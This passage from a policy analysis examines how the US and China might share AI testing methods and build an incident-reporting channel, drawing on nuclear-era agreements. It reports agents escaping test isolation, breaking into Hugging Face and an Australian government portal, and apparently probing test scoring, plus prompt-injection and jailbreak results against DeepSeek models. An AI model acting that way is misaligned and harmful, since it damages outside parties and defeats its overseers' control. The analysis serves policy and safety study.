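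China has more legal power over its companies. The Cyberspace Administration can demand a security assessment before a service opens to the public, which makes "ensure" an easier word for Beijing to sign. But the Asia Society paper finds no Chinese body that both specialises in the risks of the most advanced models and has authority over them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched by Chinese institutions in February 2025, is a network whose members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several members test models, but the network itself does not, so it is not an equivalent of CAISI, although it can look like one from abroad. Chinese testers also appear to work less closely with AI companies than CAISI does.

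In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also promised to test their own models when they signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). They agreed to red-team the models, which means having testers deliberately try to make them misbehave, and to be transparent about what the models can and cannot do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments, which gives them more official weight than a private pledge. An earlier pledge by the same alliance of companies contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so these promises might become law too.

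The sample clause would accept any of these testers because "are tested" doesn't identify who does the testing. An intelligence agency with a classified benchmark and a company checking its own product would both satisfy it.

### Which abilities count as dangerous

The June order concerns only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's work also covers biological and chemical weapons. Its tasks include looking for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported when the center took its present form in June 2025.

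China's mandatory tests have mostly dealt with content. For example, the technical standard TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, required developers to assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and later groups include discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could get a perfect score.

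Chinese thinking about risk has since widened. In September 2025, the same committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which addresses cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of human control over AI systems, and introduces a way of grading risks. The Asia Society paper calls the framework the closest thing China has to an official list of the dangers of advanced AI. The framework identifies risks for companies to consider, but there is little evidence that Chinese regulators now require tests for them.

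Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But they judged the degree of overlap themselves, and they collected the documents in April 2024, before the United States revoked one of the most important ones. Two governments can also mention the same risk and test for it very differently, or not at all.

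The clause would therefore need to list the dangers to test for. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest three: offensive cyber operations, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest to start with, because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. Cyber is the hardest, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and would be reluctant to discuss how it measures a model's hacking skill. Yet the June order sets up a formal threshold only for cyber.

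### After a bad result

A state that promises only to test its models can still release one after an alarming result, and neither country has fully worked out what should happen then. In the United States, a high score on the NSA's benchmark leads to early access for the government and for jointly chosen trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. This gives defenders a head start, but the order provides no power to stop the release.

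China's filing system can stop a release, since a service that fails its assessment should not open to the public. That power is clearest for the content risks that the system developed around, and the 17 companies' commitments don't fill the gap for other risks. Singer contrasts these commitments with the ones that 16 mostly Western companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments centre on "red lines" that a model should not cross and on what the company will do if it crosses one. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign them. Singer suggests that Beijing may have thought red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show support for the AI industry.

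A second duty could still be procedural. The clause might also require a named senior official to decide in writing, after a bad test result, whether the release goes ahead. The government could still approve it, but someone would have to take responsibility, and the result would be harder to ignore. This duty would change American practice more, because the decision now belongs to the company.

The same written decision could go into a record with the model's name, the date of the tests, the testers, the dangers they looked for and the methods they used. The other state might still be unable to check any of this. The United States is becoming less open about testing even at home. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing research. The American companies that signed a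 White House accord in September promised internal evaluations and outside audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

### What CAISI tested when it tested DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows that "tested" can mean many different things. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to study Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

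Some tests measured how easily an attacker could misuse the models. Testers planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) would read while working. Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI rated the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow these instructions. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Other tests compared cost and performance, and one found that DeepSeek's models repeated what CAISI considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

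Most of CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models would fall outside the sample clause, which is about dangerous abilities. The hijacking and jailbreaking tests measured safeguards. The cyber tasks did measure an ability, and the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of them than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI presented that as an American strength, but under the clause it would make the American model more worrying. The test for party narratives has an equivalent in China, where regulators check that answers don't violate socialist values, so each government has treated the other's preferred political content as a defect in a model.

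DeepSeek had promised red-teaming nine months earlier, and CAISI's figures don't prove that it broke that promise, because a company can test a model in good faith with weak attacks, find few problems and report a pass. But Singer had noted in January 2025 that an earlier DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak, so the company had reason to know about the weakness.

Beijing would have reason to suspect the evaluator's motives, since CAISI's duties include informing the U.S. government about international AI competition. According to the Asia Society paper, this makes the center an awkward diplomatic counterpart, even though it has the most expertise. But the size of the jailbreaking gap is hard to explain by bias alone, and because the weights are public, a Chinese laboratory could repeat the tests and publish its own figures.

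A later American evaluation of a Chinese model came closer to the meaning of the clause. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). It includes ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model given a known software vulnerability can build a complete working attack on it. This measures a single dangerous ability, and the results include margins of error.

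### Sharing methods but not results

Each government could explain how it tests its models while keeping the scores secret. The leading state would learn whether Chinese tests cover the dangers it fears, and could help make the models that anyone can download less dangerous. The trailing state would save time and money. The UK institute took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy test, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in just over five hours.

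The fine line that Sheehan sees between testing for an ability and building it comes from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a supply of tasks and an automatic way to score them, and a good test of hacking skill provides both. A developer who received ExploitBench could use it to measure a model, or train the model on it until it became good at writing attacks. Training on the test would also spoil it as a measurement, because a high score might then mean only that the model had practised those tasks.

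The danger depends on how much detail the two sides share. The following table orders the possibilities from least to most sensitive.

| What one side explains | What the other side gains | How it could help build the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers it tests for | It can find gaps in its own list | Very little, though the list shows what the first side fears |
| How it runs tests: who the testers are, whether safeguards are off, how many attempts a model gets | More reliable tests of its own | Very little |
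| How testers draw out a model's full ability, for example with special tools or instructions | Fewer dangerous models that look harmless | The same techniques make a model more useful to an attacker |
| The tasks themselves and the scoring system | A ready-made test | A developer can train on them |

Sheehan proposes weighing a technique's gain in safety against its gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The figures are illustrative, and there is no agreed way to measure "25 per cent safer", but the comparison works for easy cases. For example, a rule that testers should first remove a model's safeguards improves every test, and a developer would learn almost nothing from it about making a model better at hacking.

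If direct technical exchange proves too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing, which roughly corresponds to the first two rows. Washington might be able to go a little further and share old tests. Once American models can complete a test easily, it reveals little about how far they have advanced since, but a Chinese regulator could still use it to see when a Chinese model reaches the same level. A Chinese developer could also train on the test, so sharing would be safest for dangers where passing the test is far from being able to cause real harm.

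## What would an incident channel oblige each side to report?

Governments can exchange testing methods at any pace, but a warning about an accident is useful only if it arrives in time. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September therefore needs more exact rules than a discussion of testing does, and neither government has published any. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), American officials went into the pre-summit talks proposing alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, but each government would presumably decide for itself which incidents qualify.

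Negotiators will have to decide which events qualify, whether warnings are required or optional, how soon to send them, and what details to include. They will also have to decide who receives the warnings and whether that person can ask questions. Governments have faced all of these choices before, with nuclear weapons and reactors.

### Which events qualify

The Soviet-American accidents agreement of 1971 required each side to tell the other about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk.

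Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to give warning if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another country. The United States and China have both joined, so each already owes the other this kind of warning about its reactors.

The two tests would select different AI incidents. In the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story on 18 September, and *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays it. *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model had combined secret American intelligence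 with public data and invented the conclusion. The Americans discovered the error only after aircraft carrying armed personnel had taken off to intercept the ship.

This would probably qualify under a risk-of-war test, since an armed boarding could have led to fighting. It might not qualify under a test of harm across borders, because the ship came to no harm. The reverse would be true if an American company's AI agent accidentally deleted records at a Chinese hospital, which would harm people in China but be unlikely to start a war.

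The most detailed proposal for a US-China channel is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, endangering life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. This definition is closer to the Chernobyl convention than to the 1971 agreement. The ship case probably would not qualify, because once the Americans had found the error, they only had to call off the interception.

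The definition also fits poorly with the theft of a powerful model, which Elmgren and Koh want the channel to cover, because copying a model's weights endangers nobody on the day it happens. The Chernobyl convention avoids this problem by covering likely radioactive releases as well as actual ones, and an AI definition could do the same.

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asks whether a market crash would count as an incident. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University recommends organising the wider dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. A crash that began when many companies' trading systems reacted to one another would be a systemic risk. It would be hard to report because no single model had failed and no one company would know the cause.

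### Whether warning is a duty

The hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow in June 1963 required each government to keep its own end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, but it did not require either to send any messages, including warnings. They set up the direct telegraph link for emergencies because messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the previous year.

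President Lyndon Johnson used the line in June 1967 to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate an Israeli attack on the Liberty, an American ship in the Mediterranean. He had no obligation to do so, but Soviet commanders could have misread aircraft flying towards a war zone, so the message protected both sides.

The 1971 agreement requires warnings for the most dangerous events. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may inform the other or ask it for information. The Chernobyl convention likewise requires warnings when radiation may cross a border and allows them for other accidents.

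Elmgren and Koh want the AI channel to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. They prefer the word "notification" because "reporting" suggests regulation. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, makes the same distinction. It uses "reporting" to mean a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event, and "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange in several directions.

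A voluntary channel is also easier to get accepted in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, objects to signing anything. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a formal agreement restrains the side that honours it and helps the side that cheats. This objection applies less to a duty to notify than to a limit, because an honest state might embarrass itself by reporting but would not fall behind in building AI.

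The weakness of a voluntary channel is that neither side can infer anything from the other's silence. If Beijing had a duty to report serious incidents and sent no message, Washington could take that as a claim that none had occurred, and could accuse Beijing of breaking its word if one later came to light. If reporting were optional, Beijing could say that it had chosen not to call. The 1971 formula offers a compromise in which warnings could be compulsory when the other side might mistake an AI incident for an attack, and optional otherwise.

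### How fast the warning must come

The 1971 agreement requires notice "immediately", and the Chernobyl convention requires it "forthwith". The convention's drafters had a recent example of delay. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation on the 28th. Moscow first announced the accident publicly that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

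With AI, it's less obvious when a reporting deadline should start to run. A reactor's operators know at once that it has exploded, but a company may not notice for weeks that one of its agents has entered somebody else's computers. A deadline that runs from the event would be impossible to meet in such cases. One that runs from the company's discovery would be fairer, but companies would then have less reason to look hard for incidents. The government's deadline can only start later, when the company tells it.

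*Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary by Lee and Hedlin, points out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September sets no reporting deadlines and doesn't require them to notify regulators. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for companies to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. An American promise of prompt warning would therefore depend on whether and how quickly companies chose to tell the government.

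China's formal rules put it in a better position. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But Lee and Hedlin note that several Chinese ministries share oversight, and that many of the people with the most technical skill work at research institutes that can't demand to see a company's internal records. The government could therefore receive a report quickly but take longer to get it to someone who understood it.

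The existing US-China lines would also delay incident reports. Elmgren and Koh say that a call on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries, needs 48 hours' notice. A wait that long would have lasted through most of the AI attack on Hugging Face in July.

### What the message contains

The Chernobyl convention is the most useful model for an incident message. A state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, its known or assumed cause, and the general characteristics of the radioactive release. It must provide weather data and describe the protective measures outside the plant. These details help neighbours protect people, and a state can supply most of them without explaining how its reactor works.

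Elmgren and Koh propose something similar for AI, with a standard template for factual and technical information. They would exclude intelligence, disputes over AI governance, and attribution (statements about who was responsible). That last exclusion goes too far if it applies to the sender's own conduct. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The obvious message is "these agents came from one of our companies, and we did not order this", which is a statement about who was responsible.

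The table lists what a message could contain, from least to most revealing.

| Part of the message | What the other side can do with it | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened and which systems it affected | Check those systems and repair them | That the model can cause this kind of damage |
| Whether it was an accident and whether it is still going on | Decide against retaliating | Very little |
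| What the sender has done to stop it | Judge whether the danger has passed | Something about the sender's safeguards |
| How the agent got in | Close the same hole elsewhere | How skilled the agent is at hacking |
| What the agent's task was, what tools it had and why it went wrong | Avoid the same mistake in its own laboratories | How the developer builds and tests its agents |

### Who answers, and whether they can ask questions

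The 1963 line connected heads of government, which suits a crisis but not a routine technical warning. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow the following year. Officials staff them around the clock and exchange notices that other agreements require, such as those for missile launches. Either side may also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. Because the centers handle routine traffic, their staff know the link works before an emergency.

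Washington and Beijing have had their own lines since 1998, but the lines have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh recount that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. China also left the defence line dormant when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

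In each of these cases China refused contact to show its anger at the United States. It would be tempted to do the same with an AI channel, so Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel and to exchange messages regularly outside emergencies. They suggest that the State Department, which already hosts the nuclear center, run the American side with technical help from CAISI, and that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration run the Chinese side.

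In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose making notification part of a standing series of meetings, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They would also adapt the existing defence communication lines for military AI, and an incident like the false report about the Chinese ship would be handled there.

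A channel to the right office can still fail if that office can't act. The Asia Society paper argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". The R Street Institute's narrower complaint is that the US Treasury, whose secretary leads the talks, is suited to tariffs and currencies but "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

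Questions are useful because an early warning is nearly always incomplete. Under the Chernobyl convention, a state that has given warning must respond promptly, as far as reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for more information. The same rule would work for AI. If an American AI agent had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing could ask which machines the agent had touched, but not how it had performed in other tests. Godek and Elmgren also propose consultation and review after an incident, when officials would have time to decide what they can safely explain.

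### Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. By 22 July, newspapers were covering OpenAI's role (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*).

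This incident might not have been reported through a US-China channel. One American company's agents had attacked another American company, so a duty to report cross-border harm would apply only if the agents had also reached systems or files belonging to people in China. Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face, so the US government would at least have had to check whether that had happened. A duty to report loss of control would apply wherever the damage occurred.

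If such a duty had existed, Washington could have reported on 16 July that someone had attacked an important platform, but not who. It could not have identified the source until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A short notice might have read: "AI agents under test at an American company entered another American company's systems between 11 and 13 July. The company has moved to contain them. We are checking for effects in China." Beijing would have received it about two days before the press reported much the same thing.

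Even that short notice would have revealed that American agents could escape from a test and break into a well-known technology company. But on 26 August METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published far more detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. A rival interested in how OpenAI's agents behave would learn more from that report than from any likely government warning.

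China contributed to the response without an official channel. According to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), a Chinese model helped contain the incident.

### The Australian portal, June to September 2026

In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and the government learned of it only in September. Australia would not have received a warning through a US-China channel, because it would not be a party to it. But this case is closer than the Hugging Face case to what the channel is for, because a private company's agent in one country entered another government's system.

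If the portal had been Chinese, the three-month delay would have caused most of the harm. Its security staff might have found traces of the intrusion in July and followed them to an American company. Without a message from Washington, they would have had good reason to suspect espionage. A warning in September would then have looked like an excuse Washington prepared after being caught. If the staff had found nothing, the late message would still have been useful, but Beijing would have wanted to know why it took so long.

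The remedy for such a delay depends on its cause. If a company knows about an intrusion in June and waits, a deadline for reporting to its own government would help. If it doesn't discover the intrusion until September, a deadline wouldn't help, and the company would need to monitor its agents better. A channel between governments can't fix either problem by itself. Australia is also a close American ally, so Washington probably wouldn't warn Beijing any faster.

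If the files were poorly protected, a notice about such a case would reveal less about the model's abilities than the Hugging Face notice would. It would be harder to decide whether to explain how the agent got in. The Chinese owner of the portal would need that explanation to fix the weakness, but American intelligence agencies might prefer that the weakness stay open. The Chernobyl convention offers no guidance here, because the information that helps a neighbour protect itself under that convention rarely helps the sender spy on that neighbour.

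### Whether an equal duty falls equally

The state with more advanced agents will probably have more incidents to report, because an agent has to be quite capable to break into another company by accident. American companies have produced this year's best-known cases. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations*, 2026) and reported a fourth incident in September. OpenAI expects such attacks "to become more commonplace" as models get better at hacking, so the number of notices would grow.

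The number of known cases also depends on who publishes them, so it can't show whether Chinese agents cause fewer incidents. Open-weight release widens the difference. OpenAI can check its records to see what its agents did, but as Lee and Hedlin note, a developer that has published a model's weights has much less idea how people use it. Bessent spoke of each country warning the other about "its" models. If a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, Beijing may have no way of knowing, and it could reasonably deny that it was responsible for reporting the incident.

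Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategy at OpenAI, urged American negotiators in November to weigh what they share against what they can expect in return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Counting messages would make the exchange look worse for Washington than it is, because Beijing would already know much of what the American messages contained. Suppose American companies have ten serious incidents in a year and publish eight, while Chinese companies have four and publish none. If both governments report everything, Washington sends ten notices and Beijing sends four, but Beijing learns of only two new incidents while Washington learns of four.

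That calculation assumes that Beijing would report all four. Beijing would have more to lose than Washington from reporting honestly, because each notice would reveal something still secret, and newspapers would be less likely to expose it if it stayed silent. So the trailing state could learn more than it told, but mainly because American companies publish so much, which they would do without a channel.

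Counting notices also leaves out what the sender gains. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against bargaining over the channel is for both governments to see roughly the same risks, so that neither feels it is doing the other a favour. If a company's AI agent gets into a foreign power grid by accident, the company's government wants the other side to know it was an accident, even if the other side has never sent it a warning.

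The usual answer to the remaining worry about secrets is to report only effects and containment: what happened, which systems were affected, whether it is over, and what the sender has done about it. In his 1967 message, Johnson told Moscow about the attack on the Liberty and what his aircraft were doing, but not that the Liberty was an intelligence ship. An AI notice could similarly omit the model's name, test scores and instructions, and the Hugging Face notice sketched above would still have been useful without them.

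Some information would leak anyway. A rival that received monthly notices could estimate how often American agents escape control, and could infer what the agents can do from the kinds of system they entered. These clues would matter most for unannounced models. A government could reduce the leak by reporting minor incidents together every few months and sending immediate warnings only for serious ones.

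The limit would cause more trouble in the kind of emergency Kahn describes, in which an AI system hacks banks around the world and copies itself onto servers in many countries. Kahn doubts a call would do much beyond giving the other country time to protect its financial system. To do more, Chinese operators would have to find the copies on their own servers, which they could do only if Washington told them what the model's files looked like or how it behaved when it spread.

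## Why might the trailing state accept equal procedures, or refuse them?

In the emergency that Kahn describes, Chinese operators would depend on information that only the American side had. That dependence is a trailing state's most practical reason to want shared procedures. A promise to warn would give it some notice of the leading state's accidents, and a promise to test might prevent some of them.

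### Reasons to accept

Equal procedures also treat the trailing state as an equal. In late September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the new dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, had been more specific in an essay during the May summit, which aisafetychina summarises. She defines reciprocity as both sides exchanging incident reports, methods of evaluating models and ways of detecting deepfakes, and says China would not accept "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Beijing already faces something close to that, because CAISI tests Chinese models whether or not China agrees. A shared rule would at least give Beijing a say in the wording.

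A procedure also leaves the trailing state free to catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, who had wanted agreements that limited China's AI development, told a panel this autumn that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this has good reason to refuse a ceiling on its models, whereas a duty to test them takes some time but doesn't limit what it can build.

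Keeping results secret lets the weaker side hide how weak it is. This matters less in AI than in weapons, since anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it. But China still has unreleased models, military systems and a stock of advanced chips whose size foreigners can only estimate. An agreement that did not require China to disclose any of these would be easier for it to sign.

Some support for talks comes from close to the Chinese state. During the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, argued in an essay that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective framework for AI, citing Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast the risks were growing. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said before the summit that the two countries should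 "check brakes before setting off". As aisafetychina cautions, experts' views are not government policy, though they help shape the debate in China.

### Wu Riqiang on the weaker nuclear power

China's nuclear diplomacy is a reason to doubt that any of this will be enough. Americans at nuclear dialogues often ask why Beijing won't negotiate the kind of safety measures that Moscow accepted during the Cold War. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, answers that the theory behind those measures came from two superpowers in a similar position. Washington and Moscow each feared that the other might strike first, and that fear alone could have started a war neither wanted. Hotlines, risk reduction centers and launch notices eased the fear for both.

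Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, argues that China learned something different because it was much weaker. In January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War, its leaders decided to build nuclear weapons. The United States later made more threats over Taiwan, and the Soviet Union made its own during a border crisis in 1969. Wu's longer article, *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), describes how this history led to a tradition of putting the building of forces ahead of reassuring rivals, and of keeping those forces as secret as possible. Secrecy matters more for a small arsenal than for a large one, because an enemy that could find all the weapons might destroy them.

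#### The test ban

Wu's main example is the effort to stop nuclear testing. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into the Limited Test Ban Treaty before it had a bomb, but Beijing refused. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it issued a statement calling the treaty a "big fraud" meant to preserve the three countries' monopoly (Rust 2025, *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*). China eventually signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, by which time the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45.

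China and the United States accepted the same duty to stop testing nuclear weapons. But tests show designers whether a warhead works and how they might improve it, and the United States had run about 23 times as many as China. Wu says the treaty locked the Chinese programme at a low technical level, particularly in reliability and new warhead designs. Chinese officials had come to expect that the superpowers would do all the testing they needed and then write treaties to restrict everyone else.

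The closest AI equivalent of a nuclear test is a large training run, not a test of a finished model, because both add to what a country can build. A treaty that banned training above a certain size would repeat the problem of the 1996 test ban, because American laboratories would keep everything they had learned from earlier runs. A duty to check finished models for dangerous abilities doesn't stop anyone from training the next one. The test ban therefore gives a trailing state a good reason to refuse limits, but a much weaker one to refuse procedures.

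#### Refusing measures that cap nothing

But China has also been reluctant to accept nuclear procedures, and this is the part of Wu's case that bears directly on AI. In November 2023 American officials proposed missile launch notifications, a crisis hotline and arrangements to avoid dangerous encounters in space. None would have limited Chinese weapons. The following May, the day after the Geneva talks on AI, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's top arms control official, told the Senate that China had declined another meeting and had sent no substantive response, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

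Wu thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to see avoiding nuclear risks as an interest they share with Washington until they believe their own forces could survive an American first strike. Until then, information that makes the Chinese force easier to find or predict mainly helps the stronger side. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) describes a related Chinese argument that, because China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, most risk reduction measures would do little except make its ability to retaliate less secure.

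Wu argues that Beijing should give more weight to reducing risk now that its stockpile has grown from around 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. He asks Washington to help by restraining its own programmes and accepting that each country can devastate the other. He also defends the informal dialogues, funded by the Pentagon until 2019, that trained many Chinese arms control experts. His account implies that a weaker power can be expected to become more willing to accept procedures as it becomes more secure.

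#### Weakness or politics?

The same refusals can also be read as a response to unstable political relations. According to research published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Chinese officials say China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. China's launch-notice agreement with Russia fits this reading better than Wu's. Russia's arsenal, like that of the United States, is many times larger than China's, so weakness alone can't explain why Beijing agreed to launch notices with Moscow but would not discuss them with Washington.

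The two explanations lead to different expectations for AI. If politics matters most, China may accept procedures while relations are good, as they mostly have been in 2026, and drop them in the next dispute over Taiwan. If weakness matters most, its willingness should depend on how secure it feels about its own AI, however well the two presidents get along. In 2026 China agreed to set up an incident channel for AI, roughly what it had ignored for nuclear weapons in 2024. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because relations had improved in between and the channel has not yet been used in a crisis.

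### The white paper of November 2025

Beijing's fullest official statement on these questions is the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), its first white paper on arms control in two decades. The government says each country should decide on nuclear transparency voluntarily and according to its own conditions. It considers openness about "intentions and policies" the most useful kind at present, and counts its promise not to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical example. It also argues that nuclear states differ too much in their forces, policies and security for any risk reduction measure to suit them all.

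This position is only partly compatible with procedural reciprocity. A government willing to explain its policies but not its forces could also say which dangers it tests AI models for and keep the scores to itself. But if every country chooses its own measures, no country owes another the same duty. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, concludes that the paper treats transparency as a matter of national discretion, not a reciprocal obligation. A Chinese statement published by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that cooperation on nuclear risks should advance only as far as mutual trust allows.

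The government also presents China's small number of nuclear tests as proof of restraint, whereas Wu considers it a handicap. It says the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first. Analysts at the Australian university UTS (2025) take this as a sign that the government is more interested in evening up the nuclear balance with the United States than in arms control itself, and they link that to the tradition Wu describes.

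The pages on AI have a different tone and cover only military uses. They begin by calling for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. Beijing says it will not join an AI arms race, asks major countries in particular to be prudent, and calls for a quality control system and a way of responding to risks. It wants an international framework for military AI with the United Nations at its centre. The pages do not mention telling other countries when something goes wrong.

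Mokry finds Beijing more willing to discuss norms for AI than numbers or verification of nuclear weapons. That may be because norms require less of China, which nobody has yet asked to accept AI inspections as intrusive as opening a missile base. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (2025), she expects China to keep combining limited openness about operations with strict secrecy about capabilities, and to avoid symmetric constraints. An identical duty to test is a mild symmetric constraint, so even equal procedures could meet some resistance.

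In the white paper, Beijing also objects to "discriminatory and exclusive" standards drawn up by blocs of countries, especially as an excuse for sanctions, and to technological barriers that keep countries from developing technology for peaceful purposes. A bilateral deal with Washington is somewhat at odds with this position. Cai says that AI governance can't become a closed club of a few technological powers, and Guo wants the UN to have the central role, though he praises the dialogue.

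### Is there an AI equivalent of a survivable deterrent?

Wu's condition makes sense for nuclear weapons because a nuclear force can be big enough to deter an attack even when the other side's is much bigger. If an American first strike had destroyed 95 per cent of China's warheads, 13 of its 260 would have survived in 2015, and 30 of its 600 in 2025. If Chinese leaders think 30 are enough, it hardly matters to them whether the United States has 3,000 or 5,000. The weaker side can then discuss accidents without worrying about the gap.

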